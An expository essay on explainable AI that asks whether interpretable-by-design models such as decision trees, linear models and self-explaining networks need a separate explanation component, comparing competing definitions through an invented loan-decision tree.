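# Whether Interpretable-by-Design Models Need a Separate Explanation Component

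## Interpretable models, explanation components and the question at issue

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. For example, a model might use facts about a loan applicant to predict whether she will repay. Some models are small and simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish, and researchers call these interpretable models, or models that are interpretable by design. Others, especially neural networks, contain far too many numbers for anyone to follow, and most work in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) has focused on producing explanations for them.

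An explanation component is any part of a system, distinct from the function that makes the prediction, that produces explanations for a recipient. The recipient is usually a person but can be another system. People disagree about whether a readable model needs such a component. A lender with a small enough model could print it on one page and give it to an applicant. Some would consider that page her explanation, while others would say the system still has to pick out the part that concerns her, put it into words she understands and get it to her.

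### Models a person can read

A decision tree is a branching set of tests. A case starts at the top, called the root, and each test sends it down a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tests along the way make up the case's path. A learning algorithm builds the tree by repeatedly splitting past cases, each time looking for a test that separates the outcomes well.

The path for one prediction usually contains far fewer tests than the whole tree. According to *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025), a prediction from a tree of depth *d* involves at most *d* tests, while the tree can hold up to 2^*d* − 1. At a depth of six, the limit the paper sets for its own trees, someone checking a single case reads at most six tests but may have to read 63 to check the whole model.

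A decision list, or rule list, is a series of if–then rules in a fixed order. The first rule that fits a case gives the prediction, and a final "otherwise" rule covers any case the others don't fit. One can think of it as a decision tree with a single long branch and a leaf at each step.

Linear models work by weighing instead of sorting. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write the general form as

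*y* = *a*₀ + *k*₁*x*₁ + *k*₂*x*₂ + … + *k*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is a feature of the case (income, age, amount owed), *a*₀ is a baseline, and each coefficient *k* gives the direction and strength of that feature's influence. The model is sparse if all but a few of the coefficients are zero, so that only a few terms remain to read. Even then there is a catch, which Mumuni and Mumuni point out: when two features move together, as income and savings often do, their separate coefficients no longer give a reliable account of what each contributes.

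A scorecard is a linear model with its coefficients turned into small whole numbers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, includes one for sleep apnea. The clinician adds up the points for the rows that apply to a patient and reads the result off the total. Lenders have also long used scorecards. According to *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), which surveys models for lending, lenders traditionally sort each characteristic into bands and assign points to each band, while newer algorithms such as SLIM and FasterRisk learn the points directly from data.

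The last type, the generalized additive model, relaxes the linear form. It replaces each coefficient with a curve:

*F*(*x*) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *β*₀ is a constant and each *f* is a function of one feature, which can rise, flatten and fall again, so a person can plot the curves and inspect them one at a time. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to predict deaths from pneumonia and found that it had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real in the data, but only because doctors had treated asthmatic patients aggressively. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) retells the case and concludes that an unreadable model would have applied the same rule to the next asthmatic patient and nobody would have noticed. However, every curve in an additive model contributes to every prediction, so there is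 no short path to pick out, and explaining one case takes as much reading as explaining the whole model.

There are other types too. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) sorts interpretable models into families based on feature importance, rules and instances. An instance-based model predicts by comparing a new case with stored ones. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, describes an image classifier that finds the most similar stored images and returns their most common label; showing those images fully explains the prediction.

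Molnar is also wary of calling any of these models interpretable without specifying which part. He would reserve "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and very sparse linear models, if he used the term at all. A person can still interpret a single coefficient in a regression with hundreds of features, or follow one path through a tree too large to understand as a whole.

### Models explained after the fact

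A neural network makes a prediction by passing the input through many layers, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights and applies a non-linear transformation. One prediction can take millions of multiplications. Each is simple and can be inspected, but no human can keep track of how they combine.

People accept this because opaque models are often more accurate. SLDS LMU's *Inherently Interpretable Models*, a set of lecture slides from a Munich statistics group, compares four models on bicycle rental data. A single decision tree has a typical error (root mean square) of about 982 rentals, and a linear model has one of about 800. The error falls to 653 with a random forest, which averages many trees, and to 638 with boosting, which adds up many trees fitted in sequence. These figures come from one dataset, and the gap varies from problem to problem. *A Step Towards Inherently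 Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) attributes the prevailing preference for explaining opaque models to an assumption that making a model readable always reduces its accuracy.

A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a method to a model that has already been trained. Many such methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, altering the data and summarising how the outputs change. LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) explains a single prediction by making many altered copies of the input, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a sparse linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as an account of which features moved the prediction. SHAP, another widely used method, divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory. Counterfactual methods search for changes to the features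 that would make the model return a different, desired result.

The weak point of the approach is faithfulness, which means that an explanation correctly describes what the model computes. LIME's linear model is an approximation fitted from outside, so it may describe something else. A model that is interpretable by design avoids this problem because the parts a person reads are the ones that make the prediction. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this difference as a criterion. It counts a method as intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Changing a test in a decision tree changes some of its predictions, whereas changing a coefficient in LIME's linear model has no effect on the neural network it explains.

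In practice the line is less clear, as two of Molnar's examples show. Logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, is on every list of interpretable models, yet its raw coefficients mean little to most readers until someone converts them into odds ratios. Stating the effects as probabilities takes a further calculation, which can also be applied to opaque models. In the second example, one multiplies each feature value in an ordinary linear regression by its coefficient and subtracts the average of that product over the data. The results are the Shapley values, which people usually class as post-hoc explanation, even though the calculation looks like simply reading the model. So even a model that everybody agrees is readable may need some processing before it answers a particular person's question.

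### The disagreement, and a loan tree

The Alan Turing Institute's *Intrinsically Interpretable Models* gives the common textbook view that interpretable models are transparent by design and let users understand their decisions "without requiring additional explanation techniques". By contrast, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) hold that a decision tree's interpretability is not enough to make it self-explainable, in their review of 105 studies, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*.

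People on either side could agree about every branch of a decision tree and still disagree about whether it needs a separate explanation component. In an invented example, a lender decides on loans with a tree that uses three facts about each applicant: whether her debt is high, whether her current employment is short or long, and whether her income is sufficient.

```
Is debt high?
|-- No:  Is income sufficient?
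|        |-- Yes: approve
|        |-- No:  refuse
|-- Yes: Is employment short?
         |-- Yes: refuse
         |-- No:  Is income sufficient?
                  |-- Yes: approve
                  |-- No:  refuse
```

One applicant has high debt, short employment and insufficient income. At the root her high debt sends her to the employment test. Her employment is short, so she arrives at a leaf marked "refuse". Her path is "debt high, employment short", and the lender can show it to her, along with the rest of the tree if she wants it. Nothing is hidden. She may still have questions:

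- Why did the lender refuse me?
- Why did it not approve me, as it approved other people?
- What would I have to change to get the loan?
- Why does the lender use these rules and not others?

*Questioning the AI* (2020), by Vera Liao and colleagues, treats an explanation as an answer to a question, which varies with the user and the situation, and compiles a bank of questions that people may ask an AI system. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) lists the bank's categories, which include "Why", "Why not", "What if", "How to be that" (what it would take to get a different result) and "How to still be this" (what could change without altering the result). The applicant's first three questions fit categories in the bank almost word for word. Her last question is harder to place. The bank has relevant categories for the data that go into a system, its performance and how it works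 overall, but she could have full answers to those questions and still want to know what entitles the lender to treat short employment as a reason to refuse.

SLDS LMU, which teaches the textbook view, concedes part of this. Its slides list as an advantage that interpretable models need no additional model-agnostic methods (methods that work on any model from outside), which removes a source of error. They list as a disadvantage that interpretable models do not provide every type of explanation, and add that methods for the missing types remain useful. Their example is the counterfactual explanation, which the applicant wants when she asks what to change.

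### What "explanation component" can mean

Engineers who write requirements for explainable systems distinguish the system that needs explaining from the system that explains it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) draws this distinction and allows the means of explanation to be anything from a subsystem to a separate system. At least three quite different things are called explanation components.

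One kind of explanation component extracts answers from the model itself. Given the finished tree and a particular case, it works out something true of the tree that a reader might not see at a glance. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) studies how hard it is to compute two kinds of answer. A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever her other features are, and from which no value can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change could alter the prediction, again with no unnecessary members. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a related tool that derives from a decision tree the rules behind a given outcome and the rules that would lead to a different one, on the grounds that real trees are often too large to understand directly. The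 Alan Turing Institute likewise warns that people struggle to follow deep trees with many levels and conditions. Everything a correct extraction procedure returns follows from the tree, so it adds no separate judgment about the case.

A surrogate, by contrast, is a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the first and shown in its place. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) describes surrogates as interpretable models that give an approximate explanation of a more complex model. Because the explanation is approximate, the two models can disagree, and the recipient then gets an explanation of a decision procedure that the lender does not use. A surrogate would be pointless for the loan tree, which is already as simple as any imitation of it. This is less obvious for an interpretable model that has grown large. *How Simple Can It Get?*, for example,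 starts from interpretable equations already fitted to financial data and derives shorter, more readable rules from them. Such rules are an extract if they always give the same result as the equations; otherwise they are a surrogate.

The third thing is a generator of text or dialogue, which turns what the model or an extraction procedure provides into sentences, pictures or a conversation. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, generate written explanations for the outcomes of decision trees, including contrastive ones that address a conflict between the prediction and what a user might reasonably have expected. Beyer and colleagues describe two further examples built on collections of trees, one with a simple conversational interface and one that pairs a graph with natural-language text. For the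 loan applicant, a template would be enough: "We refused your application because your debt is high and you have been in your job for a short time." Even that sentence involves choices that the tree does not determine, such as whether to mention her income.

A single product can combine all three, but each needs its own justification. One could consistently hold that the applicant needs an extraction procedure to find out what she should change, that a surrogate would only mislead her, and that the need for generated text depends on whether she can read a tree diagram. Some of the disagreement between the textbook view and its critics may also come from this ambiguity. A reader could accept both judgements, because the methods that SLDS LMU consider unnecessary probe a model from outside, as LIME does, whereas the trees that Beyer and colleagues accept as explanatory have text, graphics or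 dialogue added to them.

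## What "interpretable" and "explainable" mean

Researchers disagree about what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean as much as they do about "explanation component". Some treat the two words as synonyms. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) quotes three different published distinctions between them.

### What makes a model readable

In 2016 many papers declared their models interpretable without saying what they meant by it. That was the complaint of Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, who then split the transparency of a model into three properties:

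- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense taken alone.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the procedure that learned the model. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution.

The loan tree is easy to simulate, since no applicant faces more than three tests. Whether it is decomposable is less clear. "Is income sufficient?" is easy to understand, but the lender must have set a threshold, and an applicant who doesn't know it can't tell which branch she is on. Algorithmic transparency can't be judged from the drawing, which doesn't show how the lender arrived at these tests.

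Lipton holds that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not interpretable simply because of their type, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list. The usual lists of interpretable models tend to ignore this. Even in a decomposable model, individual weights can be hard to interpret. In his example, a linear model that predicts flu may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the other features include old age or a weak immune system. Researchers still use his scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same three properties, and keeps its ordinary decision trees simulatable by capping their depth. Whether a model is interpretable by design therefore depends partly on the limits its designers set.

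According to Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Cynthia Rudin instead defines interpretability as a set of constraints on a model's form that come from knowledge of the domain, such as additivity, causality or monotonicity (increasing a feature can push the prediction in only one direction). The loan tree is monotone because lower debt, longer employment or a sufficient income never turns an approval into a refusal. A credit analyst could check this in a minute and would find it useful to know. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, accept that such constraints let designers judge whether a model deserves trust, but object that the definition neglects people without the designers' expertise. They also note that it does not require simulatability, so a model could satisfy all the constraints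 and still be too big for anyone to work through.

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) looks only at how well a person can grasp the whole function that a trained model computes, and finds that linear models and trees are readable for different reasons. In a linear model, an extra £1,000 of income adds the same amount to every applicant's score, so a reader who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. In a tree, knowing how the model behaves in one region of cases tells a reader nothing about the next. People grasp a tree from the top down, because the splits give every region a short description.

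Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to grasp: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single features, and more interactions between features. These don't combine into a single scale. For example, a small tree can contain interactions among several features and still be easy to read. Räz concludes that interpretability comes in degrees and takes several forms, but he rejects Lipton's suggestion that the term is ill-defined, because one can state what the reader grasps for each type of model. That seems right for whole functions, but Räz deliberately leaves out the explanation of single predictions, and the loan applicant is asking about a single prediction.

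### Explanation as an answer to someone

The standard account of explanation in this field is Miller's (2018) *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveys more than 250 publications, mainly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to one another. Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and stresses three features of the answers people give.

Explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

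Explanations are also selective. People pick one or two causes from many and do not expect a complete list. In another of Miller's examples, a program classifies pictures of arthropods, and a user asks why it labelled one picture a spider rather than a beetle. The reply is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, and it can leave out the eyes and wings.

Finally, explanations are social, in that the person explaining adjusts what she says to what she thinks the other person already believes.

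Some why-questions may have no foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, and then want an unbroken account of its causes. An applicant who is curious in this way might be happy with the complete tree.

The distinction in Miller's account that matters most for the loan tree is between attributing causes and explaining. Extracting a chain of causes and displaying it is attribution. A person may use the display to work out an explanation for herself, but in Miller's view nobody has given her one, and he doubts that lay users could work one out for most AI models. Yet he also equates interpretability with explainability, defining both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and an explanation is only one way to reach that understanding. So by his definitions, the loan tree can be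 explainable to an applicant even if nobody has given her an explanation.

Köhl and colleagues treat explainability as a software requirement and define it relative to a recipient. A system is explainable by some means, to some group, in some context, and a claim that it is explainable isn't definite until all three are specified. The loan tree may be explainable to loan officers at their desks but not to applicants reading a phone screen. Sokol and Flach describe a related account by Bohlender and Köhl, in which the recipient comes to understand by processing the explanation. Neither account requires the means to be software, so it could be a clerk or a leaflet.

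### Passive and active senses

In a 2019 survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguished interpretability from explainability in a way that many later authors have adopted. As Sokol and Flach summarise it, interpretability is a passive characteristic of a model that lets people make sense of it, while explainability is an active characteristic that consists of the steps a model takes to clarify its workings for an audience. By these definitions, the printed loan tree is interpretable regardless of what is done with it later, but it is not yet explainable.

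Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, distinguishes the terms in much the same way. He uses "interpretability" for how well a given person can understand the decision process by looking only at the model, and "explainability" for methods of presenting information that the model does not display. Even a simple model leaves out plenty of information, including which past cases influenced it most and how important each feature is overall. He illustrates the gap with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different when plotted but produce nearly identical regression lines, so someone who has only the line cannot tell which dataset it came from.

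Leblanc concludes that interpretability and explainability complement each other, and the examples support him. His argument is weaker where it assumes that explanations are simplifications and therefore "necessarily wrong", though less so for simple models. That fits surrogates, but a sufficient reason computed exactly from a decision tree leaves things out without stating anything false.

Other authors use the two words in almost the opposite way. Saeed and Omlin propose that explainability provides insights to an audience to meet a need, and that interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021), argue that complexity does not stop a thing from being explainable, so even neural networks are explainable. They define interpretation as turning an explanation into a more understandable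 one. They could call the printed loan tree an explanation and a plain-English letter about it an interpretation, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would call the tree interpretable and the letter an explanation.

Sokol and Flach tried to bring some order to this by starting from understanding. They define explainability as insights that lead to understanding and put the definition into a formula, which Sokol and Vogt write as

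Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Context)

In this formula, which is not meant for calculation, transparency stands for what one can see of the model, and the bar means "given". The context covers the situation of use and the recipient's background knowledge, whereas the 2021 version included only background knowledge. Reasoning is the step from seeing to understanding. Sokol and Flach suggest checking whether the recipient has understood by questioning them, much as a teacher sets an exam. They add that being able to reproduce a model's steps is not enough, since a person can carry out a procedure without understanding it. If so, a person may be able to simulate a model, in Lipton's sense, and still not understand it.

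Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary but insufficient for comprehensibility. In their scheme, comprehensibility also requires reasoning, which a person, an algorithm or the two together can do. When a tree is shallow and its features are meaningful, a reader who knows how to follow branches does all the reasoning herself. Their argument therefore doesn't establish that the system needs an explanation component.

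### A criterion for inherent explainability

Most of these definitions would be hard for a regulator to apply. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) aims to replace "we know it when we see it" with a test. It defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. A model is explainable under this definition if it has an accurate explanation that the audience can understand and that serves the purpose.

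To apply the test, an analyst draws the model as a graph, with nodes for the inputs, calculations and outputs, and arrows for the values that pass between them. The analyst then adds annotations, each consisting of a part of the graph, a hypothesis about what that part does, and evidence for the hypothesis. The evidence may be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part and observing what changes, as long as the audience accepts the method. Merry and colleagues do not count a bare list of important features as an explanation, because it contains no claim about how the model behaves, although it could serve as evidence for such a claim. They also limit the evidence to the model itself, so a fully explained model can still be wrong about the world.

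The annotations need two kinds of coverage. Structural coverage means that every node falls under some annotation. Compositional coverage means that further annotations explain how the parts combine. For example, if one part of a model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure, a reader who understands both parts still doesn't know whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks. The paper calls an explanation well-formed and global when both kinds of coverage are complete and every annotation is valid.

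Merry and colleagues then distinguish "explainable" from "explained", which other authors treat as the same. A model is explainable if a well-formed explanation of it exists. It is explained once somebody has produced and verified one, so a model can be explainable for years without being explained.

The paper's text presents the test as only a sufficient condition, so failing it proves nothing, but the formal definition of inherent explainability uses "if and only if". This inconsistency matters for neural networks. The paper considers a small dense network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output. Its 336 connections give 2^336 possible sets of connections, about 10^101, in which one might look for meaningful parts. That is too many to check, but it doesn't show that no explanation exists, which would have to be true for the network to count as unexplainable under the definition.

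The main demonstration is a full explanation of PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. It has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. The model forms a weighted sum *η* of these and converts it into a risk:

Risk = 1 − *S*₀^exp(*η*)

*S*₀ is the chance that a reference patient goes five years without such an event. For women, it is 0.9832. A woman of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol ratio, with none of the other risk factors, therefore has a risk of about 1.7%. If she smokes, exp(*η*) rises from 1 to 1.86 and her risk rises to about 3.1%.

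The explanation has 12 annotations for individual predictors, four that combine these into groups (demographics, biomarkers, behaviour and other illnesses, and treatment), and one that combines the groups. Interactions are included in the annotations for individual predictors. For example, the diabetes annotation includes the fact that the relative effect of diabetes shrinks with age. An AI tool drafted the explanation after about two minutes of prompting and 15 minutes of processing. The authors spent roughly two hours refining the draft and then reviewed it closely, but the paper has an unfilled placeholder for the hours of review.

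The review missed some errors. The smoking annotation puts the extra risk for ex-smokers at 15–25%, but the hazard ratios printed beneath it are 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, an increase of 8–9%. The diabetes annotation gives a hazard ratio of about 2.04 for women aged 40, but the coefficients beside it imply a ratio of about 2.5. The paper's rules require evidence to support the hypothesis it accompanies, so this explanation is not yet well-formed. Anyone could correct the figures without changing the model, so PREDICT may well be explainable even though the claim to have explained it was premature. The method does make these errors easy to find, because it puts each hypothesis next to its evidence.

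Merry and colleagues wrote these annotations for academics who have experience with predictive models. A patient who wants to know why her doctor is worried would need a different explanation. The researchers acknowledge that their framework does not assess whether an explanation is useful to the person who receives it.

### Four hard cases

The definitions mostly agree about a small tree with familiar features. They come apart on less convenient models.

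Merry and colleagues discuss a linear regression with 10,000 features. Each coefficient is easy to annotate, so structural coverage is complete. The composition can be described as "All 10,000 features combine additively", but this tells the reader only that the model is linear. They dismiss the description as formally valid but empty, and say that the model would need meaningful groups of features, which may not exist. Lipton would deny that the model is simulatable. Räz's account is more favorable, because each feature still has the same effect everywhere, although a reader's overall grasp weakens as inputs accumulate. Sokol and Vogt point out that additivity lets a reader study a few chosen features and ignore the rest. They could all be right, because they are judging different things.

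A huge decision tree poses a similar problem, because each path can be short even if the whole tree contains a million tests. Lipton anticipated this and suggested two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. The tree satisfies only the second. It also reveals a gap in Merry and colleagues' criterion. They cover the composition of a tree by stating that exactly one path matches any input and that the prediction is the value at its leaf. They call this statement simple and comprehensible, but it is true of every decision tree, however large, and is no more informative than the sentence about 10,000 features. The coverage test therefore doesn't exclude the huge tree, though their earlier requirement that an audience understand the explanation does.

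Sokol and Flach would use an algorithm to reason about a huge tree. The algorithm could, for example, find a neighbouring leaf with a different prediction and report what separates the two. Sokol and Vogt call such an explanation endogenous because it comes from the model's own structure. The size of the tree therefore does not make the explanation less faithful.

The third case, also from Sokol and Vogt, has no such remedy. They describe a sparse linear model trained on embeddings, which are features that another program has computed and that mean nothing to a person. The model might have only three terms, so anyone with a calculator can simulate it, and an algorithm can work out exactly which term would have to change. But the answer would be something like "raise feature 17 by 0.4", and Sokol and Vogt say that reasoning of any form is of little help here. The model is simulatable but not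 decomposable, so a component that only extracts facts from it will return facts nobody can use.

In the fourth case every feature is familiar and every rule is short. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, consider a decision tree learning the boundary *y* = *x*. Suppose *x* is an applicant's debt and *y* her income, and the lender should approve anyone whose income exceeds her debt. An ordinary tree compares one feature with one fixed number at a time, so it can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If both features run from 0 to 100,000 and the staircase has 25 equal steps, the tree needs 49 tests and gets about 1% of the possible cases wrong. The tests can be arranged so that no path has more than six. An applicant might learn that the lender refused her because her debt was between 40,000 and 44,000 and her income was below 42,000.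 That explanation is faithful to what the tree did, but she could easily read it without realising that the lender is in effect comparing her income with her debt.

Sheh and Monteath say that such rules are as informative to a human as the weights in a neural network. That is an overstatement for two features, because anybody who plotted the staircase would notice the diagonal, but nobody could plot ten features. "Income must exceed debt" is a clearer explanation than the tree's rules, but it is slightly inaccurate for this tree, so whoever writes the applicant's letter has to choose between the rule she would understand and the rule the lender applied.

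### A capacity or something delivered

Much of the disagreement is about whether "explainable" means that someone could explain a model or that someone already has. If the lender has printed the loan tree but nobody has yet explained it to the applicant, the tree is explainable only in the first sense.

| Definition | Is the loan tree explainable to her at this point? |
|---|---|
| Miller | Yes, to the degree that she could understand the cause of the decision |
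| Köhl and colleagues | Yes, if some available means would make her understand |
| Merry and colleagues | Yes, if a suitable explanation exists, but it is not yet explained |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | No, only interpretable |
| Saeed and Omlin | No, because nobody has given her an insight that meets her need |
| Sokol and Flach | Not until she or someone else has reasoned from the tree to an understanding |

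The top three definitions describe a capacity, while the bottom three describe something delivered. Much of the disagreement would disappear if everyone used Merry and colleagues' pair of terms to say which they mean. The textbook view that a small tree needs no additional technique is plausible if it means that the tree is explainable, but much less plausible if it means that printing the tree has explained the decision to the applicant.

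Some disagreement would remain after the change of vocabulary, partly about which means of explanation count. If any means will do, a lender can call nearly any system explainable on the grounds that a patient enough engineer could explain its decisions. Sheh and Monteath give the extreme case of a computer that prints the contents of its memory after every instruction, and they reject it because nobody could understand the printout. But ruling out unreadable printouts doesn't settle whether the lender may rely on the applicant's own reasoning or must provide a person or program to do some of it for her.

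People would also still disagree about what she has to understand. Someone who follows Räz will ask whether she understands how the tree treats applicants in general, while someone who follows Miller will ask whether she knows why it refused her and approved the person she has in mind. She could know that while understanding very little of the rest of the tree. Whichever standard they choose, they would need evidence about applicants, as well as a definition, to tell whether a typical applicant could meet it using only the printed tree.

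## Competing definitions of a self-explainable model

Researchers use the terms self-explainable, self-explaining and self-interpretable for at least three different things: a model that a person can read, a model that returns an explanation with each prediction, and a system that explains its own behaviour as it runs. If the label fits the loan tree, the lender would seem to need no explanation component, but whether it fits depends on which meaning is used.

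### The model is the explanation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that develops measurements and standards, released a draft report on explainable AI in August 2020 and invited comments from the public. In its announcement, NIST gave the example of a loan applicant who wants to know why an AI system turned her down. In the final version, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles for any system that is meant to be explainable:

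- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
- Explanation accuracy: an explanation correctly reflects the reason for an output or the way the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

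To count as explainable at all, a system must satisfy the first principle, which requires it to have an explanation or contain evidence that someone can access. This is easy to meet because the explanation doesn't have to be correct or intelligible. ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020) reprints the slightly stricter draft wording, in which systems "deliver" evidence or reasons for all outputs. The draft would have required the lender to send something out with each decision, whereas under the final wording a printed tree in a filing cabinet is enough if people can access it.

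Phillips and colleagues use the term "self-interpretable" for models that "are themselves the explanations", and give decision trees and regression models as the most common examples. The whole tree explains the model, and the path one applicant takes through it explains the decision about that applicant. The model people read must also be the one that makes the decisions, so a logistic regression doesn't count if it is only a surrogate for another model.

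The draft called these models "self-explainable", a term some commenters disliked. Rudin asked NIST to use "interpretable models", which she called the correct historical terminology. Clark, of the company Monitaur, wrote that self-explainable models have the property of interpretability, which he distinguished from explainability. The final report uses "self-interpretable" instead, but it still says that the model is the explanation, so the new term changes the claim little.

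In a more substantial objection, Haga and Vickers of the Institute for Defense Analyses doubted that a regression with thousands of features would be meaningful to anyone. They asked NIST to check each type of "self-explainable" model against all four principles. The final report's section on self-interpretable models contains no such check, but one can do it for the loan tree. The tree contains its reasons, so it satisfies the first principle. Whether those reasons are meaningful depends on the applicant. The tree's explanations are accurate because the path through the tree is the procedure that produced the decision.

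The loan tree does not meet NIST's knowledge limits principle. It gives every applicant an answer, even a retired one for whom "Is employment short?" makes little sense, and it has no leaf that refers a case to a person. Someone would have to add a check for such cases. So a model can be its own explanation, in NIST's sense, and still not satisfy NIST's principles for an explainable system.

The vocabulary has continued to shift. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) reserves "self-interpretable" for neural networks built to reveal their own reasoning and calls decision trees and linear models "naturally interpretable".

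### An explanation with each prediction

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, put decision trees and self-explaining models in separate categories. Trees are inherently interpretable, whereas self-explaining models "provide additional outputs" that explain a single prediction. These outputs can be heatmaps over an image, intermediate values that stand for recognisable concepts, or text.

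One of their examples is ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches of a new picture with typical patches from its training data and bases its prediction on the similarities. Its explanation for classifying a bird as a sparrow can be that the beak looks like the beaks of other sparrows. Rudin's comments to NIST cite ProtoPNet as an example of a "truly interpretable" network. Dai and Wang's later paper on a prototype-based network for graph data (2025) has "self-explainable" in its title.

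Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give the most exact definition of this type. They start with a linear model and make it more flexible in steps. First they let the coefficients depend on the input, so that a neural network can compute a new set for each case. Then they replace the raw features with a few higher-level concepts, which the network can also learn. Finally, they allow other ways of combining the results besides a plain sum. A self-explaining model has the form

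*f*(*x*) = *g*(*θ*₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*), …, *θ*ₖ(*x*)*h*ₖ(*x*))

where *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the degree to which concept *i* is present in the input *x*, *θ*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight of that concept for this input, and *g* combines the products. The explanation of a prediction is the list of pairs (*h*ᵢ(*x*), *θ*ᵢ(*x*)).

For example, suppose such a network decides on loans using three concepts: indebtedness, job security and adequacy of income. For one applicant, it scores the presence of these concepts at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, and computes weights of −2, 1 and 1.5. The products are −1.8, 0.2 and 0.45, and their sum is −1.15. The network refuses the loan because the sum is below zero, and the three pairs of scores and weights show that indebtedness outweighed the other two concepts.

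The form alone guarantees very little. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that if the weights can vary freely with the input, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore add conditions:

- *g* keeps the contributions separate, as a sum does, and a larger contribution never lowers the output.
- The weights are stable. Near any input *x*₀, ‖*θ*(*x*) − *θ*(*x*₀)‖ ≤ *L*‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₀)‖ for some constant *L*, so a small change in the concepts can't produce a wild change in the weights.
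- Each concept is interpretable.
- The number of concepts, *k*, is small.

The last two conditions depend on the application, as the paper acknowledges, so even this formal definition relies on someone's judgement about what people can read. To encourage stability, the paper adds a training penalty that grows when the weights do not match how the output responds to small changes in the input.

They then evaluate explanations by three criteria. Explicitness is whether the explanations are immediate and understandable. Faithfulness is whether the concepts with high scores matter to the prediction, which they test by setting a concept's weight to zero and measuring how far the predicted probability falls. Stability is whether similar inputs get similar explanations. In one test, they added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The predicted probability changed by no more than 0.0001,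 but the explanations from several post-hoc methods changed visibly. The explanations from their own networks were much more stable.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola assessed explicitness only by looking at examples. The network's learned concepts have no names, and a person has to work out what each one represents from the training images that activate it most. They write that one concept "seems to be associated with diagonal strokes". The recipient of an explanation also doesn't learn why the network produced these weights for this input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the model as simple locally but not globally, and the loan applicant in the example would not know why her debt had a weight of −2 when another applicant's might have −1.

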